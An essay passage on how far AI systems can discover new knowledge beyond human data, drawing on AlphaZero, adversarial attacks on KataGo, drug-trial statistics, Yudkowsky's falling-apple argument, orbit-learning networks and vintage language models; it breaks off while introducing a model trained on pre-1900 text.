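If AlphaZero found ideas that people had missed, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

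The student in that second test was an early version of AlphaZero. After 50 passes through a small set of positions illustrating one idea, it handled new positions of the same kind as well as a version that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Even a system that can learn through self-play alone can learn much faster from well-chosen examples.

The researchers then gave puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

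| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

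The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at that level already do. They also learned only from examples, because nobody could describe the ideas adequately in words. AlphaZero's discoveries are therefore somewhat like the manioc recipes, which people could copy without knowing why they worked.

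### What self-play can miss

A program that trains against itself learns mainly from the positions its own style of play produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it would have lost to human amateurs.

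Its most successful trick is to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help during the games. He said a human would find the threat quite easy to spot.

Good players have little reason to let such rings form, so KataGo had probably trained on very few of them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried training on more rings, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, so narrow experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Human players rarely meet these rings either, yet they can see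 that a surrounded group is in trouble whatever its shape. The programs therefore also seem to have learned a less general idea of when stones are safe.

### When practice can replace history

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because it had exact rules, a way to tell with certainty who had won, and games that were quick and easy to repeat. Few subjects offer all three. If a simulation gets the rules slightly wrong, a learner will become good at the simulation and may come to rely on the simulation's errors. Without a way to check results, nothing corrects the learner when it is wrong.

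The need for cheap repetition comes from chance. Suppose a player wants to know whether a new opening raises their chance of winning from 50% to 52%. By the usual statistical standards, the number of games they need with each opening is about

2 × 7.85 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the chance of winning, *d* is the difference they hope to detect, and 7.85 is a constant that allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. That comes to about 9,800 games with each opening. At AlphaGo Zero's rate of 68,000 games an hour, both sets together would take less than 20 minutes. A political consultant with a new campaign method that was just as helpful would need almost 20,000 elections.

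Patel makes a similar point about language models. AI companies train them on tasks whose results can be checked, but he argues that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt exactly the same task from the same starting point. He uses this to explain why models have improved faster at programming than at operating a computer through its screen, even though it is as easy to check whether a shopping order went through as whether a program works.

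To train a model to program, a developer can make a thousand copies of some software with a feature missing and have a thousand agents try to add it. But the developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. The developer would instead have to build replicas of Amazon, Gmail and all the other sites and programs people use, which currently takes a lot of work.

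Patel also mentions that pretraining includes less visual material and that video quickly fills a model's context. Either could explain the slow progress at computer use, which is therefore only moderate evidence for his argument. He expects the gap to close anyway once AI models can build good replicas themselves. The argument is stronger for tasks that nobody can replicate. A lawyer learns whether a strategy worked after months or years, and can't rerun the trial with one question changed to see whether it mattered. Models may get better at such work by practising other things, but Patel considers it an open question how much.

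Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the learner wins roughly half its games at any skill level. A beginner facing a world champion would lose every game and get the same score whatever they tried.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics meets most of these conditions. The rules of logic are exact, failed attempts use only computing time, and programs such as Lean can check a proof step by step if it is written in a formal language. But mathematics has no evenly matched opponent to keep the difficulty suitable, so a learner can face problems that are too hard and get no reward to learn from.

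The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI on 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, the AI solved two, or about 3%, though two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The result is impressive because the problems had no known solutions, but it is far short of what AlphaGo Zero achieved in Go.

Even a correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. This was a useful literature search. Lean can't catch this kind of error, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

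On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without one could contain errors. As of 7 October, mathematicians have not had time to review them all. For results with a Lean proof, reviewers mainly need to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, since a slight mistranslation can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. The other results need a human referee or a formal proof, and either will probably take much longer than a day.

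Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from only the rules of Go, language models start from the mathematics that people have already written down, so they only save time on the next step. An AlphaGo Zero of mathematics would start from axioms and work out everything else. It could easily verify its proofs, but it would also need a way to tell which theorems matter, and mathematics has no equivalent of winning a game. Nearly all the statements that follow from the axioms interest no one, and mathematicians judge the exceptions by standards they have never fully written down.

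### Where practice takes time

A robot can sometimes practise in simulation, because physicists know the laws that govern moving objects. This works fairly well for walking, but less well for folding laundry or cracking an egg, where small errors in the simulated friction or softness matter a lot. The alternative is to practise with real objects. At one minute per attempt, a single robot arm would need more than nine years to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. A thousand arms could do it in less than four days, but someone would have to pay for the arms, repair them and replace the materials they used up.

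More money would therefore speed up robotics considerably. It helps less when each attempt takes a long time. Finding out whether a treatment's effect lasts five years takes at least five years, however many patients take part.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei lists five things that could hold back even an extremely intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, for example, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He still expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, and predicts that biology could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years.

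The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them, and argues that the later stages have their own speed limits. When mistakes are dangerous, developers need experience from real use to make a product reliable, and they can only get it gradually, which is why self-driving cars needed years on the road. People and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes longer still.

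Both views can be tried on a single experiment. Suppose an AI system designs a drug to prevent heart attacks, and 2% of the patients in question would normally have one each year. Researchers give the drug to half the volunteers in a trial and a placebo to the rest. If the drug multiplies the risk by *r*, the number of heart attacks they need to observe before they can be reasonably sure that it works is about

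4 × 7.85 / (ln r)²

with the same constant as before.

| Effect of the drug | Heart attacks needed | People in a four-year trial | People in a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk by a quarter | 380 | 5,400 | 21,700 |
| Reduces risk by half | 65 | 1,100 | 4,400 |

This supports part of Amodei's case. He argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects, and that better drugs would get through trials faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. In the table, doubling the drug's effect cuts the size of the trial by about four-fifths. Recruiting more people also shortens the trial. Better ideas and more money could therefore cut much of the time a trial takes.

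Doctors may also want to know whether the drug is still safe and effective after five years. Finding out takes five years, however good the drug is and however many people volunteer. If the whole project would otherwise take ten years, half of them for laboratory work, an AI system that did the laboratory work instantly would only halve the total. One such project is still compatible with Amodei's forecast, because thousands of trials can run at the same time. But sometimes one trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. If 50 years of progress includes five such trials in a row, it will take at least 25 years. His forecast requires such sequences to be rare, or the trials in them to be much shorter.

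Prediction can replace some laboratory measurements, as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes have done. The most likely way to shorten clinical trials is to measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. But researchers trust cholesterol because earlier trials followed patients for years, and a new measure would have no such record. Plausible substitutes have also failed badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths. In a trial reported in 1989, patients taking either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than those taking a placebo.

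Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a drug would spread slowly, but adoption, which they emphasize, matters less to the five-year wait for evidence. That wait would be just as long in a society eager to use every new drug as soon as it could. A more eager society could start prescribing the drug after the first year and collect the remaining evidence from its patients. The benefits would then arrive four years earlier, at the risk of repeating what happened with the heartbeat drugs, but the society would learn the five-year effects no sooner.

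## How much theory can be drawn from data

A five-year drug trial limits what people can know only if nobody can work out the result beforehand. A sufficiently intelligent machine might need much less evidence than people do. Much of what physicists learned from expensive experiments might then follow from observations anyone could have made centuries earlier. In that case, people's reasoning ability would be the main thing limiting them to the knowledge of their period, and a better reasoner could go beyond it.

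### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made an extreme version of this claim in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might favor Newton's theory, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

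In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars start to flicker, encoding a picture of about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Another picture arrives every ten years. Some scientists guess from the first picture that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. To test such guesses, they show gifted students only the first eighth of the picture and see how well the students' theories predict the rest. By the third picture, the scientists have worked out much of the physics. The aliens sending the pictures live so slowly that hardly any time has passed for them. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of us as these humans are of the aliens.

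The argument behind the story starts from how wastefully people use evidence. Physicists had known since the seventeenth century that light and heavy objects fall at the same rate, which was Einstein's starting point, but nobody drew his conclusion from it for more than two hundred years. The laws of physics are also simple enough to write down in a few lines, and an ideal reasoner would favour simple hypotheses from the start. Yudkowsky's model of such a reasoner is Solomonoff induction, in which every hypothesis is a computer program that makes predictions. A program that is *K* bits long starts with a weight of

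2^(−K)

so each extra bit of length halves its weight. The reasoner then lowers the weight of programs that predict badly. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 1,000 bits. Then about 1,000 bits of the right data could in principle be enough to single it out. A webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million.

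### What three frames can show

Almost none of those bits help to choose between theories of gravity. When a reasoner compares two theories, it should update according to how well each one predicted the frames:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames under theory A / probability of the frames under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many pixels there are. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky, gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on.

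The frames don't even establish that the apple accelerates steadily. An object with constant acceleration has a height of

height = h + v × t + ½ × a × t²

at time *t*, where *h* is its starting height, *v* its starting speed and *a* its acceleration. With three unknown numbers and three positions, some choice of *h*, *v* and *a* always fits exactly, whatever the object is really doing. Only a fourth frame could test the formula. Infinitely many other curves also pass through the same three points. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data: several theories fit the evidence, so the evidence can't settle which is true. More frames would rule out many of the curves, but titotal points out that the 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds very little to the first 2,000.

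The measurements would also be crude. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and its 480 rows of pixels cover one metre, so that each pixel covers about 2 millimetres. The apple falls 11 millimetres, or about five pixels, further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each position could be wrong by half a pixel, the estimated acceleration could be wrong by almost 40%, though careful image processing would reduce this.

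Relativity's correction to Newton at the Earth's surface is of the order of

GM/(rc²) ≈ 7 parts in 10 billion

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. The table compares it with other effects.

| Effect | Distance | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from rest over three frames | 22 mm | 10 |
| Relativity's correction to that fall | 0.015 nanometres | 1/140,000,000 |
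| Movement of one apple towards another in ten seconds | 1.3 nanometres | 1/1,600,000 |

Even a perfect camera would not reveal the correction, because the observer doesn't know in advance how strong gravity is and would just arrive at a very slightly different value of *a*.

The last row is for two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart. titotal argues that a video of them would count against Newton, since they would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. The acceleration titotal gives for them is about ten times too low, but the conclusion still holds, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as another apple pulls on it. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

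To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume that there is an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, and guess how attraction depends on distance. Gravity gets stronger by about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre the apple falls, compared with about 5 parts in 10 million if it followed an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square law.

Simpler explanations would fit just as well. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The video might even be an animation. titotal's post shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

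The spaceship partly supports Yudkowsky, though. In 1907 Einstein began his work on gravity with the thought that a person inside a closed box couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence that thought of the spaceship might take the same step. To get to general relativity, it would also need the idea that light has the same speed for every observer, which physicists reached through decades of work on electricity and magnetism.

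Even that would fit more than one theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that fit Einstein's earlier work on light and motion but predicted that gravity doesn't bend light. Astronomers could rule it out because Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38) and starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun. Both angles are small fractions of a degree, and neither effect would show up in a video of an apple.

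### The cost of considering everything

Yudkowsky could answer that he only said the AI would consider relativity. titotal anticipates this and replies that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything. But listing the plausible theories of gravity in advance would still be useful, because a superintelligence would then know which observations could distinguish them. One eclipse might be enough to decide. On this reading, intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't eliminate them.

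The list's usefulness depends on its length. If Newton's theory takes 500 bits and relativity takes 1,000, and both fit the frames equally well, the odds against relativity remain at 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. Of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits, most are nonsense, but a great many could still fit three frames. A theory's length also depends on the programming language. This stops mattering with enough data, but with only three frames the choice of language could determine which theory comes first.

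Nobody could search such a list by brute force. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, even in principle, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Yudkowsky presents it as a theoretical limit and asks readers to imagine infinite computing power. So his argument shows that the limit is far above what people achieve, but not how close a machine could get to it.

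*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that the real problem is this gap between what follows from the data and what can be worked out in practice. Its main example is finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities. A map determines the answer, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The example is weaker than it looks, since mathematicians have exploited the structure of the problem to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places. Encryption is a better example, because an encrypted message may have only one sensible reading, yet nobody can find it in a reasonable time without the key. The parity task has a similar gap on a small scale, because gradient descent needs far more examples than are needed to determine the answer.

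The essay also rejects the idea of a superintelligence that knows nothing. It argues that intelligence consists mostly of stored abstractions that make new problems easier, and that a learner has to build each one from earlier ones. If a system starts with assumptions that suit it to physics, those assumptions are knowledge too, and they had to come from somewhere. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how long the process must take, and the essay concedes that the minimum number of steps might be small. The argument also doesn't apply to the scientists in Yudkowsky's story, who already had all their mathematics and physics when the first picture arrived.

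### Orbits without Newton's law

Researchers have tested a more modest version of the question on the motion of planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

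They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule assuming the planets stayed where they were.

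The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of planet and sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian physics should need few examples for this. When they gave it the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its answers followed. Five samples of its answers produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass, with no distance in it at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

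A planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the network couldn't have learned the masses in pretraining. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system, so that only the distance still varied. A more serious limitation is that they left out the planets' pull on one another. Without it, each planet follows Kepler's ellipse exactly, so the network could make perfect predictions without needing Newton's laws.

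Knowing the law doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and ten of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind they trained on. The test was small, and the models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

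An earlier project did recover the law, because its designers had built in much of the physics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network calculated a force between each pair of bodies. Its design made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. It then applied his second law, dividing the total force on each body by an adjustable number, which plays the role of mass, to get the body's acceleration. The network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

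Symbolic regression then tested more than 100 million formulas against what the network had learned. The best was Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the orbits better than the network did. The network's estimates of the masses were wrong by about 9% on average, but re-estimating them with the formula reduced the error to 1.6%. The masses of Mercury and Venus were harder to estimate because neither planet has a moon whose movements would reveal its pull.

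NASA calculates such positions by fitting a model of gravity to measurements, so the data were not raw observations. The model includes corrections for relativity, but even for Mercury these are only about one part in ten million, while the network's error was around 0.2%. So with 30 years of data on the whole solar system, this method found Newton's law of gravity but no sign of relativity.

*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that recovers Newton's second law and the law of gravitation from noisy experimental data, reportedly without prior knowledge of physics. The system defines its own concepts, but it works with symbolic concepts and formulas from the start and receives a ready-made collection of experiments, so it has much more help than a network trained only to predict.

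Two papers from February 2026 look at what went wrong in the orbit experiment. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate.

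Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions it received. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration. To see what the network was calculating, the researchers tried to read various quantities from its internal activity with a simple weighted sum. In the table, 1 would be a perfect fit.

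| Positions received | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network calculated something very close to Newton's force. Given 100, it mostly fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had done, and predicted more accurately. Training for accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's method here.

The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two, so they supplied part of the discovery themselves. The method also depended on every orbit having the same sun, because two positions don't show how strongly a particular sun pulls. In the original experiment, the suns had different masses. A readable force inside a network also isn't yet a law, since somebody has to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

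Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead, arguing that fine-tuning a network to predict forces can destroy what it has learned about physics. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned network had lost information about changing quantities, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. They prefer to leave the weights unchanged and read quantities from the network's activity. In the best cases on unfamiliar systems, their method gave correlations above 0.90 with the correct physics, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. For orbits, they report that their method recovered the inverse-square scaling of Newton's law. It worked poorly in some fluid simulations, especially where the network's own predictions were bad.

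This makes the original result less decisive, but it doesn't show that the network had discovered Newton's law. Liu and colleagues could read the force fairly well even from the network that mainly fitted ellipses, and a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A scientist who knew Newton's law could have applied it to the new task straight away.

### A useful answer without the theory

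For many purposes, a good prediction is enough. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, without simulating how the chain folds. Many biologists had expected that predicting the shapes would require a theory of how the forces between atoms guide a chain into place.

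One of AlphaFold's main sources of information is evolution. If two distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species therefore gives clues about which parts are close together. AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from these clues by training on proteins whose structures were already known.

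DeepMind put the number of these examples at about 170,000. They came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Researchers had worked out each structure by experiment, which could take months or years. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, the collection would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold now saves biologists much of this laboratory work because it was trained on the results of nearly fifty years of experiments.

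The lack of a theory matters in some cases. AlphaFold tends to be less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it often misses the effect of a single mutation that would stop a protein from folding properly. A theory based on the forces between atoms should cover these cases too. Physicists know the basic laws governing those forces, but calculating their effect on a whole protein usually takes far too much computing, so AlphaFold learned from examples instead.

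### Whether invention needs something more

General relativity had no such collection of examples behind it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that this is why today's language models couldn't have invented it. The paper uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a known rule, such as using Newton's law to calculate a planet's orbit. Induction generalises from cases, such as concluding from many orbits that all planets move in ellipses. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact, such as suggesting that an unseen planet is disturbing an orbit.

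Abduction can go wrong even when it is reasonable. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained Mercury's irregular orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, doesn't exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity, and he couldn't have known from the irregularities alone that the two cases were different.

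Zahavy's case against induction is that Newton's theory had almost no errors for a learner to correct. Experiments had confirmed to within one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally, and astronomers thought an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, would explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time. Deduction couldn't supply the new assumptions either, because it has to start from them. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling freely and feeling no weight, and that language models can't do this because they have only words. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can carry out such experiments.

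Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but gave them up, because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. A model that checked their work might have saved him much of that time.

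The history gives less support to the rest of the argument. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with the rule that nothing travels faster than light. That conflict was a sign of a problem even without new data, and Zahavy accepts that an AI might find such contradictions. Observations also helped. By 1915 Einstein knew that his draft theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and when the final version gave the right one, he had good reason to believe it.

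Language models can probably do some abduction, too. Zahavy describes the ARC puzzles as a test of it, since the solver has to guess a hidden rule from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, using software that preserved its reasoning. Those games are much simpler than physics, and people designed their rules to be discoverable. Still, a system that can guess such rules can form some explanations it wasn't given. The idea of weightlessness in free fall may not require a body either, since Einstein had never fallen from a roof and could explain the idea to other people in a sentence.

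The reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a jump, because every theory that a program can express is on its list from the start. A real reasoner can't go through the whole list, so it has to guess where to look. Abduction may simply mean guessing well, in which case machines could have it to different degrees. Zahavy's paper reports no experiment on this, but a model could in principle be trained only on text written before 1907 to see whether it arrives at Einstein's idea.

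## Language models trained only on old texts

Researchers could test whether Einstein's idea needed a jump by training a model only on text written before he had it, then giving the model his problem. They call such models vintage language models, a term that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford credit to Owain Evans in *Introducing talkie* (2026). A vintage model can't have read about later discoveries unless its training data accidentally includes later text. It could therefore help show how much a period limits what anyone living in it can work out.

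### Ideas that had to wait

Knowledge is limited by the concepts available at the time, as well as by the measurements. Nobody in 1800 could ask what charge an electron has, because nobody had the concept of an electron. People also need a reason to ask a question. By 1860, two of the main ingredients of general relativity already existed. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in a lecture in 1854, and Le Verrier had reported the irregularity in Mercury's orbit in 1859. But astronomers attributed the irregularity to a supposed planet, Vulcan, and had no reason to look for the answer in geometry. Physicists had to rethink gravity only after 1905, because special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory.

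People sometimes have ideas ahead of their time. In 1870 the English mathematician William Clifford suggested that matter might be nothing but curvature in space. He had no equations for this and no way to test it, so physicists could do little with the idea for decades.

Vintage models have limits that look similar. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report in *TimeCapsule* that a model they trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 produced a description of a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that produced an explanation of the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas. These answers are weak evidence about what people of the time could have thought, because a small model will generate fluent nonsense about almost anything. A well-read Victorian who heard a description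 of a computer would probably have thought of Charles Babbage's calculating engines.

### Discoveries made more than once

A period that makes some ideas unthinkable may make others likely. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention requires able people and the right existing parts, and that its timing depends mainly on the parts because a large population always has able people. Nobody could build a steamboat before there were steam engines. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population.

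The sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 cases of multiple discovery in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought that even discoveries with a single discoverer would usually have had several if other scientists hadn't stopped work when they saw the result in print. On his account, a genius is someone who makes many discoveries that other people would have made separately. Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least 32 discoveries that somebody else also made.

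A long list of repeated discoveries doesn't show that each of them was bound to happen, though. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people reaching blindly into a tree with 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly *k* people reach for a particular apple is about

1 / (e × k!)

where *e* is 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k*. The table compares this with Merton's cases.

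| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples in Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |

The numbers are close, even though no apple in the model is certain to be picked and 368 stay on the tree. Price chose the number of apples, and real discoveries differ in how hard they are to reach, so the match doesn't prove that chance is the right explanation. But Merton's list is compatible with people missing many of the discoveries within their reach. Some items on such lists are also doubtful. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the dozen or so people who share the credit for the conservation of energy had not all discovered the same thing.

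General relativity is one of the weaker examples of an inevitable discovery. Somebody else would probably have completed special relativity soon, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of its equations before Einstein's paper. The mathematician David Hilbert presented equations for general relativity in November 1915, the same month as Einstein, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer. Gunnar Nordström, who worked more independently, had arrived at a different theory of gravity.

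### Whether science could have taken another path

The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a deeper version of this dispute in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). Inevitabilists believe that any successful investigation of the same subject would reach results equivalent to ours, while contingentists believe that a different science could have been just as successful. One of Hacking's main examples was Andrew Pickering's claim that physicists could have developed a productive physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons. Hacking was inclined to think that history determines which questions scientists ask but has much less influence on the answers once a question is definite.

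A more concrete example comes from quantum mechanics, where Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 that waves guide particles along definite paths. Most physicists preferred the view that a particle has no definite path until someone measures it. In 1952 David Bohm showed that de Broglie's approach could give the same predictions as the standard one. James Cushing argued in 1994 that de Broglie's approach could have become the standard view if events had gone slightly differently. An inevitabilist can reply that two theories with the same predictions count as equivalent results.

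Inevitabilists often challenge their opponents to produce the alternative science. Léna Soler's *Are the results of our science contingent or inevitable?* (2008) considers how much this demands. An alternative physics would need its own instruments, training and decades of work by thousands of people, and people have developed only one physics this way. Vintage models could make a second attempt much easier. If several of them, trained on the same old texts, kept reaching the same theories people did, that would support the inevitabilists, but fairly weakly, because the models would have inherited the same questions.

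### The test Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses Einstein to explain what he thinks AI still lacks. In an interview with Big Technology, he says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all human cognitive abilities, should be capable of "actually coming up with a new theory of physics", which he contrasts with solving a problem such as protein folding. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asks whether a system could "come up with relativity back in the days that Einstein did" with the same information. He thought the AI systems available when he spoke were "still pretty far away" from this. Levine and colleagues report that he proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and then requiring it to find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

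A 1911 cutoff makes the test much easier than an 1899 cutoff would. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and his argument that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He had also predicted that the sun bends starlight, though by half the right amount. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and Italian mathematicians had developed the calculus that Einstein would need for curved spaces. The model would have to combine these results and find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein four more years.

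A fair version of the test would also need training text in the right languages. Einstein and Minkowski published in German, and the largest vintage models are trained mainly on English. English-speaking physicists did discuss special relativity, but a model trained only on English would miss most of the work available to Einstein. No one appears to have run the full test yet.

### A model from before 1900

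Michael Hla tried an earlier and harder cutoff in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described to it experimental results that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, asked it to explain them, and had a modern language model judge its answers.

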